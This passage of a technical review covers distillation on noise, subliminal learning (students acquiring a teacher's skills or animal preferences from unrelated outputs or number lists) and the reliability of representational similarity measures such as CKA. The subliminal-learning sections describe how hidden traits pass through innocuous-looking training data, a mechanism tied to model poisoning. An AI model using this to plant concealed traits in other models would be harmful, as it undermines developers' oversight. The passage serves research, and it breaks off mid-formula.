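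An investigator with no real images can also search for inputs that the teacher recognises. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) starts from smooth colour gradients and picks a class for each image. It nudges the image in random directions, observes how the teacher's confidence in that class changes, and moves the image towards higher confidence until it reaches 99.9%. This requires only the teacher's outputs. A CIFAR-10 student reached 88.0% accuracy with 40,000 such images and 91.3% with 200,000, compared with about 95% for the teachers. Stopping the search at 60% confidence lowered the 40,000-image result to 82.5%. The search took about 900 queries per image, so it takes much more computation than drawing noise.

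A shared architecture seems to matter less than these conditions. In Raikwar and Mishra's CIFAR-10 experiments, a student with the teacher's architecture scored 87.1%, a smaller version 86.0%, and a network of a different design 82.5%. The third network also scored slightly lower when trained on real labels, so part of this small gap reflects differences in the networks' abilities. A shared architecture doesn't guarantee success either, as the notMNIST student and Yavuz and colleagues' noise student show. Two networks with the same architecture can still start training from different random weights, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) examines noise distillation when the student starts from the teacher's initial weights.

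## Why does starting from the same weights change the result?

A student that starts from its teacher's initial weights can learn a task by copying outputs unrelated to it. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) built networks with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 outputs. Ten outputs represent the MNIST digits, and the other three, called auxiliary outputs, have no assigned meaning.

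Kitkana and Arora made two identical copies of an untrained network. They trained one copy, the teacher, on 50,000 labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The other copy, the student, then learned to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of uniform noise. It never received a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs. Yet over 100 repetitions, the students classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly (range 26.3% to 76.0%), compared with about 10% for guessing.

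Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, named it subliminal learning and devised the digit experiment that Kitkana and Arora repeated. Distillation on noise can also work when the student and teacher start from unrelated weights, but in those cases the student copies the outputs that the task uses.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports controls for a similar network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
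|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
| No distillation | 8.4% |
| Same initial weights, training only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Same initial weights, training only the auxiliary output weights | 8.4% |

The student therefore learns about digits through its hidden layer, which feeds both the auxiliary outputs and the digit outputs.

### The first training step

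Let θ₀ be the list of shared initial weights, and suppose training moves the teacher by a small amount D, to θ₀ + D. For a probe x, let J(x) be the Jacobian of the copied outputs, a table of how much each output changes per small change in each weight. At the start of distillation, the teacher's copied outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)D. If the student minimises half the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is

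step ≈ η · F D, where F = the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the probes

and η is the learning rate, a positive number. The inner product of this step with D is

η · average of ‖J(x)D‖² ≥ 0.

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the probes are. The inner product is zero only if, to first order, D does not change the copied outputs on any probe.

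If D was a single small gradient step on the task loss, it points in the direction in which that loss falls fastest. A student's step then cannot raise the task loss if its inner product with D is non-negative, again to first order. This conclusion does not hold for every D that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has a slope of −2 along the first and +1 along the second. A small move in the direction (1, 1) lowers the loss. If the copied outputs depend only on the second weight, the student moves in the direction (0, 1), which raises the loss even though its inner product with D is positive. A fully trained teacher has taken many steps, so the conclusion may not hold for its total movement.

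With different initial weights, the argument fails at once. If the student starts from θ₁, the same approximation gives

step ≈ η · F D + η · F(θ₀ − θ₁).

The second term is usually much larger than the first, and it points towards the teacher's random starting weights, which contain no information about digits. The approximation is also unreliable over such a large distance.

### Many steps

Even when student and teacher start from the same weights, the argument covers only the first step. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied both quantum and ordinary networks. They found that students' accuracy rose and then fell as their teachers moved further from the starting weights. Moving further makes the signal clearer but the linear approximation less accurate.

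Kitkana and Arora checked whether the student's later steps also helped it classify digits. At each of about 300 steps, they compared the gradient for copying the auxiliary outputs with the gradient for classifying real digits. Their inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in a network with 270,000 weights has a standard deviation of about 0.002.

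This slight alignment accounted for nearly all the learning. Whenever the two gradients aligned, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the copying gradient that pointed along the digit gradient. Accuracy on digits fell from 55% to 10.1%, but the curve of the students' KL divergence from the teacher on noise looked almost the same as without the removal. A shared start makes ordinary gradient descent likely to find a student that agrees with the teacher on both noise and the task, but a student can reach the same agreement on noise in a way that doesn't teach it the task.

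Repeated steps can also correct a distortion in the first one, which points along FD instead of D. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, show that if F stays constant, the share of D that the student has recovered after k steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

in a direction that F multiplies by λ. If ηλ is 0.1, the student recovers 65% in ten steps. If ηλ is 0.001, it recovers only 1% in ten steps but 63% in a thousand. Directions that hardly affect the copied outputs therefore take much longer to learn.

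### What the kernel account adds

The argument so far concerns movement in the weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* instead calculates how copying auxiliary outputs on a noise image changes the digit outputs on a real image. For one small step by the teacher on the digit and one by the student on the noise,

change in digit outputs ≈ η η′ · M Mᵀ · (−g), where M = W K Vᵀ.

Here η′ is the teacher's learning rate, and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs, so −g raises the correct digit relative to the others. W and V are the weights from the last hidden layer to the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs, respectively. The kernel K measures how much a weight change that alters the hidden representation of the noise also alters that of the digit, and if K is zero, nothing transfers. The matrix M Mᵀ never reverses a direction, so the change has a non-negative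 inner product with −g.

The formula also limits how much a model can learn from one noise image, because the rank of M Mᵀ cannot exceed the number of auxiliary outputs. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, accuracy rose sharply with the first few auxiliary outputs, levelled off between five and ten, and reached about 83% at best. More noise images can make up for having few outputs, as in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), where accuracy also reached 83% with a single auxiliary output and a very large number of noise images.

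Students that copied auxiliary outputs on uniform or Gaussian noise classified digits more accurately than students that copied them on MNIST images. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* attributes this to noise varying in every direction, which reveals changes to more of the weights. Transfer was worse still or failed with constant images, which hardly vary.

Over many steps, the kernel derivation produces further terms, because the Jacobians change and the teacher also learns from other images. The paper treats these terms as noise that averages out, but does not prove that they cancel. This treatment fits the weak but persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured.

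Zhang and Chen estimated, to first order, how much of the task-relevant part of D a student could reconstruct from the outputs it copied. In a network with 102,544 weights, the student could reconstruct 93% of it from six auxiliary outputs on 102,400 noise images. In a more restricted test, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student copied only the digit outputs on 5,000 real digits. In a network with four hidden neurons, the student could reconstruct 45% of the task-relevant part from those outputs. The networks and tasks differ too much to compare noise with real digits directly. But the second test supplied 50,000 output values for only 3,240 weights, so a large number of probe results is not enough if they provide little information about the weights that matter.

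### Which weights have to match?

Brockers and colleagues dispute that the student and teacher need to share all their starting weights. They gave parts of the student new random weights before distillation. Replacing both hidden layers weakened the effect, but it returned when the networks had enough auxiliary outputs. Replacing the auxiliary output weights nearly removed it, and replacing the digit output weights reduced accuracy to chance in every case. Convolutional students and students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher also learned something about digits if they shared both sets of output weights with the teacher.

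Each auxiliary output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. If that layer has 256 neurons, 256 independent sums determine every activation. A student that matches enough of these sums must reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer on noise, whatever its earlier weights were. If this match extends to digits, the shared digit weights turn the activations into the right answers.

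If a student's digit weights are unrelated to the teacher's, even a perfect copy of the teacher's hidden layer would give meaningless answers. A student with entirely different initial weights has this problem too, so we can't conclude from the 9.5% in the control that it learned nothing about digits.

A shared start is not always sufficient either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very large, the student's accuracy collapsed even though every initial weight matched the teacher's, mainly because noisy gradients made the student's auxiliary weights drift. Holding those weights fixed made the decline much slower. The type of input noise also matters. For convolutional students, they used smooth noise because independent pixels did not reliably activate the filters.

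### Competing accounts for language models

In the language-model version, the teacher is usually a copy of the student with an instruction or extra training that makes it prefer, say, cats. The teacher writes lists of numbers, and the student trains on them. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, students based on Qwen2.5-7B then named the cat as their favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% after training on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

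*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that this would be less surprising if the student were trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, but it is usually trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that training gives the student a similar one. Undoing the student's shift along its vector removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. Across 16 animals, the preference for an animal rarely transferred when its vector had little effect on the original model's preferences.

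Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a different result. Students imitated a steering vector when the teacher's preference had been created with one, but not when it had been created with an instruction. The two teams used mostly different models and built their vectors differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe attribute the transfer to accidental links between animals and numbers in the shared weights. When they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another.

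A single vector also seems too simple to account for some of what transfers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best steering vector did as well as the student on test inputs similar to the teacher's training examples, but on dissimilar inputs it explained only 11%, while the student explained 29%.

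Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent at a high learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model, differed between training and testing.

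Their experiments also show that a language model can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its initial weights, though less often. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

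This advantage was not consistent when Tang and colleagues trained student models to copy the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text. Those probabilities include the chance that an animal's name comes next, so they partly reveal the teacher's preference. When the researchers restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, some of the preference still transferred between copies of the same model, but almost none transferred from a small model to a larger one.

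### A narrow set of candidates

Agreement on random inputs is informative when the set of candidate models is already narrow. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, an extreme case, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B with a known steering vector added, and the student was the same model with an unknown vector, so the two could differ only in the 3,584 numbers of that vector. The student recovered between 77% and 99% of the vector, depending on the direction, by copying the teacher's full probabilities on just 500 number sequences. Random inputs determine a linear map for the same reason, because few possibilities remain once the outputs match.

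Shared initial weights narrow the possibilities less, because every weight can still change. They help most when training has changed both models only slightly, as with a base model and a lightly fine-tuned version. Kitkana and Arora's altered students show that exceptions exist even then, though producing those students required labelled digits and deliberate interference at each step.

The copied outputs also have to be precise. When Chen and colleagues' student model received only sampled tokens, it recovered much less of the vector, even with tens of thousands of sequences. The repeated steps that restore the weakly visible directions also amplify the sampling noise in them.

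## Does similarity measured on one natural dataset hold on another?

Two collections of photographs usually have far more in common than either has with noise. If a similarity score from one natural dataset doesn't hold on another, a score from noise is unlikely to do better. Comparisons between natural datasets therefore give a rough upper limit on how well scores from random probes can hold on natural data.

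In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent the similarities between 64 image networks were from one dataset to another. The networks had about 12 million to 1.4 billion weights. Thirty were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled images. Twenty were self-supervised and learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The other 14 were image-text models, which learned to match pictures with captions.

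The networks processed images from 23 datasets. Ten contain many kinds of object, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Six cover a single domain, such as flowers, pets or aircraft. The rest include satellite images, medical images, textures and faces. None of the datasets is noise. The most artificial, Dmlab, contains scenes from a simulated 3D environment.

For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues took up to 10,000 images and calculated linear CKA between every two networks, using a layer near the output. This gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated the two sets of scores for each of the 253 pairs of datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

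### Scores shift, but rankings mostly hold

The average correlation of 0.756 describes how well differences between pairs of networks carry over from one dataset to another, not how well the scores themselves do. An ordinary correlation stays the same if every score is doubled or raised by the same amount, so it would be 1 even if every pair had exactly half the CKA on flowers that it had on ImageNet. The scores often changed considerably. For example, many supervised networks looked alike on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet.

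A correlation of 0.756 preserves most of the ranking. If the scores on two datasets follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, two randomly chosen pairs of networks come in the same order on both datasets with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 77% here, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. A researcher who finds on one dataset that network A is closer to B than to C would find the same on another roughly three times in four.

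Most of the reordering happens among pairs with a middling average CKA, whose scores varied most from dataset to dataset. Pairs with a very high or very low average had stable scores. CKA cannot exceed 1, which might have compressed the variation at the top, but the pattern became clearer when Ciernik and colleagues stretched the top of the scale.

Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Wild Comparisons*, using measures that included CKA and Procrustes distance. They compared networks on out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike the training data) and on narrow parts of the training data, such as a single class. The scores changed, but changes in the similarity ranking were "small for reasonable datasets". Ciernik and colleagues point out that this work covered only a few models. A ranking of a few networks may also be more stable than a ranking of 2,016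 pairs, many with middling scores.

Brown and colleagues qualify their result with the word "reasonable," which their abstract does not define. The abstract does not mention noise either. Ciernik and colleagues' results suggest that the term has to exclude even some collections of real photographs. Pure noise is much further from ordinary data than those collections are, so Brown and colleagues' result offers no support for random probes.

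### Which networks and datasets are consistent?

The training objective had the largest effect on how consistent similarities were across datasets. Image-text models had the most similar representations overall. Self-supervised networks were less alike, but their similarities to one another and to other kinds of network were the most consistent. Similarities involving supervised networks were the least consistent, especially in comparisons with image-text models. Architecture had little effect, and model size had only a modest one.

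Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories, which may be missing from another dataset. Their other two explanations are that the layer they used in self-supervised networks may be further removed from the training task, and that self-supervised tasks differ so much that differences between the networks may be easier to detect on any dataset. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

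Training on a narrower task may also make the similarity between networks more consistent across datasets. Ciernik and colleagues compared four architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the scene networks carried over better from one dataset to another. The researchers suggest that a narrower task leaves fewer possible solutions, but each group contained only six pairs of networks.

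Datasets with many kinds of objects gave the most consistent results. Three datasets gave results that matched almost none of the others: aircraft, eye scans of people with diabetes, and slides of tissue that may contain cancer. The two medical datasets look little like photographs or each other. For pairs of self-supervised networks, only the aircraft dataset was an outlier.

The aircraft result shows that using realistic images does not ensure that similarity measured on one dataset holds on another. The aircraft images are all ordinary photographs, but they differ mainly in details that distinguish one aircraft model from another. Those details account for very little of the variation in ImageNet, so the covariances of the two datasets can differ enough to change CKA.

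Whether a similarity score holds on another dataset also depends on the layer. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained convolutional networks on ImageNet from different starting weights and compared them on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, using Procrustes alignment and two other measures instead of CKA. Early layers remained closely aligned, while deeper layers diverged in proportion to how far the images were from the training data. A score from an early layer is therefore more likely to hold on another dataset, but early layers mostly detect edges and contrast, so it is less useful for predicting the networks' answers.

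High similarity on unfamiliar inputs can even accompany failure. In *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that estimates properties of the universe from maps of gas temperature. It worked well on maps from the simulation that supplied its training data but failed on maps from another simulation. CKA between its layers was much higher on the unfamiliar maps than on the familiar ones, because the representation hardly changed from one layer to the next. The study compared layers within one network, not two networks, but its result is a reason not to treat a high score on unfamiliar data as a sign that a network is working normally.

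### When does CKA reflect a gap in accuracy?

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether networks with similar representations perform equally well. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and calculated the difference in accuracy for every pair of networks. On most single-domain datasets, such as flowers and pets, pairs with low CKA tended to have large differences in accuracy. The exception was the house-number dataset SVHN. The relationship was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate networks had low CKA.

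They explain this by the number of ways to get the right answer. A network can recognise a boat in an ImageNet photograph by its hull or by the water around it, so two accurate networks may represent different features. Flower species differ in fewer respects, so accurate networks have to represent much the same features. Some of the networks also trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that work only there.

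CKA itself may add to the effect. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that when images span many categories, CKA mostly reflects agreement about categories rather than about individual images. For example, suppose a direction that separates animals from vehicles has variance 9, and each network also has nine directions of variance 1 for finer differences. If two networks share only the animal–vehicle direction, their CKA is 81/(81 + 9), or 0.90. On photographs of dogs alone, that direction no longer varies, so their CKA is 0.

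The mixed photographs would therefore hide the fine distinctions on which much of the accuracy depends, such as those between ImageNet's more than a hundred breeds of dog. But this does not explain the accurate pairs with low CKA, for which the idea that networks use different cues is more convincing.

Even a strong link between CKA and the accuracy gap would not show that CKA predicts output agreement, because equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes.

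Representations that are equally useful on one dataset may also differ in usefulness on another. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022), training on CIFAR-10 with slight weight decay produced the best accuracy on that dataset, 94.9%. But when the representations were reused on CIFAR-100, those learned with weight decay reached 29.2%, while those learned without it reached 49.7%.

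### Agreement on the line

Output agreement often carries over between natural datasets in a regular way. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of image classifiers gave the same answer on a familiar dataset and on a shifted version of it. On many shifts, the results for different pairs fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on original data) + b.

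The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues had already found such lines for accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, with almost the same a and b.

The table covers the eight shifts in their main analysis. R² measures how well a line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column applies the fitted line to two networks that agree on 90% of the original data.

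| New data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test photographs) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test photographs) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 76% |
| ImageNetV2 (new test photographs) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 83% |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 86% |
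| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | no reliable line |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.263 | 0.226 | no reliable line |

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so Baek and colleagues used the agreement line to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. Where the fit was strong, their estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On the wildlife and tissue images, the error was about 5 points.

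The method requires running the networks on the new data to find a and b, so agreement on the original data is not enough by itself. Agreement and accuracy must also each follow a line, and the tissue slides show that this does not always hold, even for real images from the same field. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. For random forests and other classifiers, agreement often followed a line too, but with a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

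The networks must also differ enough from one another. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports tests with foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then fine-tune for particular tasks. The researchers fine-tuned many versions of one model, varying the final layer's random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the subset of examples used. Only varying the starting weights reliably produced matching lines for agreement and accuracy.

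With the other two methods, the fine-tuned versions agreed almost as often on the new data as on the original, although their accuracy fell. They probably made the same mistakes because they shared most of what they had learned. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy estimates were off by 37% of the true value with shuffled examples and by 15% with random final layers. Agreement itself is easier to predict for the shuffled versions, since it hardly changes. Versions of different foundation models also produced matching lines on language tasks.

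Even when there is a linear relationship between models' scores on two datasets under ordinary distribution shifts, the models can still differ on inputs that target a particular weakness. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, for example, differed on sentences with swapped nouns.

Baek and colleagues' eight main shifts do not include pure noise. Noise images have no correct labels, so an agreement line would have no accuracy line to match. Agreement on noise might still be linearly related to agreement on photographs, but fitting that line would require photographs. The line would also be useless if all the networks gave nearly every noise image the same label.

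### Do large models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared representation of the world, even when the models learned from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If this held for all inputs, the choice of probe dataset would matter less as models improved.

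Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each item, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted the overlap. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. They found only a very weak trend with CKA. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the scores for chance and found that most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared.

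The overlap depends heavily on dataset size. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 13.5% between a vision model and a language model on the original 1,024 items. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million captioned images, the overlap fell to 0.8%. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in searches among millions of items, so dataset size does not explain the whole drop.

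In a dataset of about 1,000 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models can match if both group pictures or captions about cars together. A dataset of 15 million items contains many cars, so the models must also agree on which cars are most alike. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a vision model whose nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose and a language model whose nearest neighbours are captions about the same make. When they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the dataset as the dataset grew, the overlap stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

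The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision model is also less general than it first appeared. Better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely when similarity was measured using ten nearest neighbours among a million items. On the original 1,024 items, the trend levelled off for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

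Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the convergence claim holds for some datasets and not others. Accurate vision models tend to have similar representations on flowers or pets, but often don't on ImageNet. A LessWrong post, *TL;DR:Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds on out-of-distribution data*, provides some contrary evidence. It repeated the analysis for image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet, and still found strong correlations. However, this is only one more dataset, and it also consists of natural images.

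Even the choice of images within a dataset can change the measured similarity. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how closely vision models agree on a single image. Selecting images by this measure can raise or lower the alignment between vision and language models.

Some of the similarity may come more from the data than from what models learn about a task. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the alignment between their networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute this early alignment largely to shared image statistics and architecture.

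The amount of relevant training data also seems to matter. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and found closer alignment for common English words than for rare ones. They propose that each model's representation of a word contains an error that shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency. A word 100 times as common would then have a tenth of the error. They expect little meaningful alignment on inputs far outside the training data, so low similarity on noise would not be evidence against convergence on natural data.

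## How much of the failure comes from the similarity measure itself?

When a score from random probes fails to predict how two networks behave on real tasks, the similarity measure may be partly responsible. Output agreement on natural inputs measures the behaviour of interest directly, so if output agreement on noise is misleading, the noise is the cause. But a representational measure such as CKA might predict behaviour poorly on any inputs. One way to separate the two problems is to use only natural inputs and check whether networks with similar representations also behave alike.

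### Low CKA with the same function

Moving the representation of a single input can bring CKA close to zero, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved. Suppose a researcher copies a table of n representations and moves one row of the copy far away from the rest. That row then supplies nearly all the variance in the copy, so the score depends almost entirely on it. As the distance grows,

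CKA → (‖x‖² / average squared length of all rows) · √γ / (n − 1),

where x is the row's original position relative to the mean and γ is the participation ratio of the original table. With 10,000 inputs, a row of average length and a γ of 9, the limit is 0.0003, although the other 9,999 rows are identical in both tables.

Davari and colleagues tested this on the last layer before the output of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the representations of a whole class without crossing any of the boundaries a linear classifier draws between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations quickly fell towards zero, yet a single linear classifier could still label over 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving the representation of just one image had a similar effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

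Davari and colleagues also manipulated CKA maps, which are tables of scores between every two layers of a network that researchers often use to compare architectures. They retrained the CIFAR-10 network with a loss that kept its outputs close to the original ones while pushing its CKA map towards a chosen picture, such as a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The resulting maps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% for the original network. In another version, where the loss pushed all the layers to have high CKA scores with one another, training had moved part of one class far from the other images, much as in the theoretical example.

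Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts need not arise in many applications. But they can arise unintentionally. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier traced high similarity among the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution when the researcher does not know how a model was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet.

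### Does similarity on natural inputs track behaviour?

CKA can also stay high while a representation loses information that matters. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* deleted the lowest-variance directions from BERT's last layer until the CKA distance from the original exceeded the CKA distance between two training runs. That required deleting 97% of the directions, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at judging film reviews from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance exceeded its own distance between training runs when about 85% of the directions had been deleted and accuracy was 70%.

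CKA misses these losses because it squares the variances. Suppose a representation has three directions with variances of 100, 9 and 9, and a researcher deletes the two smaller ones, which hold 15% of the total variance. CKA between the two versions is still 0.992, a drop of 0.8% of its range. If both versions are scaled to the same overall size, the squared Procrustes distance between them is 0.16 out of a possible 2, or 8% of its range.

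The same study then tested the measures on collections of networks. In each collection, the researchers took the best-performing network or layer as a reference and used Spearman rank correlation to check whether representations further from it also had a larger gap in accuracy. The third measure in the table, PWCCA, is based on the combinations of neurons in the two networks that correlate most strongly. The researchers could not calculate it for the image networks.

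| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | Judging film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: deleted directions and pretraining seed | Judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Sentences that expose the shared-word shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
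| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: layer and training seed | Recognising CIFAR-100 classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: training seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The high correlations come from comparisons between different layers or damaged copies, where accuracy differs widely. The correlations are much lower for pairs of finished networks, which are what someone would compare to check whether one model is a copy of another. The best result for finished networks comes from McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. The copies' representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted which ones would rely on the shortcut, so natural probes can reveal something about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But the correlations were close to zero for numerical sentences and corrupted images, possibly because accuracy varied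 less on those inputs than on the shortcut sentences.

Accuracy gaps are an imperfect test, because two networks can be equally accurate and still give different answers. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a test of whether representational similarity tracks differences in individual outputs. The benchmark covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For the accuracy and output tests, the researchers trained ten models on each dataset, changing only the random seed.

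Three of the other tests in ReSi use groups of networks trained in ways that should make them differ, so a good measure should find more similarity within each group than between groups. In one test, some networks learn from data with an artificial clue that reveals the label, while for others the clue is random. The researchers compare the representations on images or text with random clues, which matters because a network that relies on the clue and one that ignores it could give the same answers whenever the clue is correct. The last test checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers of one network as more alike than distant layers. No measure performed best throughout the benchmark.

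CKA did better in a 2024 evaluation by Bo and colleagues, where it and representational similarity analysis matched behavioural measures more closely than ridge regression, which predicts one network's activations from a weighted sum of the other's. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that many of the networks in that evaluation had random filters and performed poorly. They predict that ridge regression would do better among networks that perform well, but have not tested this. The ranking of measures may therefore depend on which networks a study includes.

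### Why one function allows many representations

The weak link between representations and behaviour has a simple mathematical cause. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation, and W₂ turns that into the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

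so replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation without changing any output.

For example, suppose a hidden layer has 100 neurons whose activations are independent and have equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output the same for every possible input, yet CKA between the original layer and the altered one is only 0.10. Probes that fail to cover the task cannot explain a low score like this.

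The hidden layer can also represent features that the output layer ignores or cancels out. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged a network's representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still had the lowest possible error on its task. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden representation but different output weights, and so compute different functions.

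Extra constraints can remove this freedom. Braun and colleagues considered the two-layer solutions that have the lowest error and, among those, the smallest sum of squared weights. For these solutions, the training data determine how similar the hidden representations of any two training inputs are, so any two such networks have a CKA of 1 on those inputs. The constraint rules out the hundredfold change above, which would raise the sum from 2 to about 10,000 if the squares of the neuron's incoming weights and those of its outgoing weights each added up to 1. Weight decay also pushes networks towards a smaller sum.

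Braun and colleagues found that networks also need task-specific representations if their outputs must withstand random changes to the weights. Robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new data do not require them. Simulations of nonlinear networks followed the same principles.

Nonlinear networks can have the same function and a CKA close to zero for another reason: duplicated neurons. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with a layer that needs only two neurons, whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. One network contains M copies of the first neuron and a single copy of the second, and the other network does the reverse. Each divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical. The score is

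CKA = 2M/(M² + 1),

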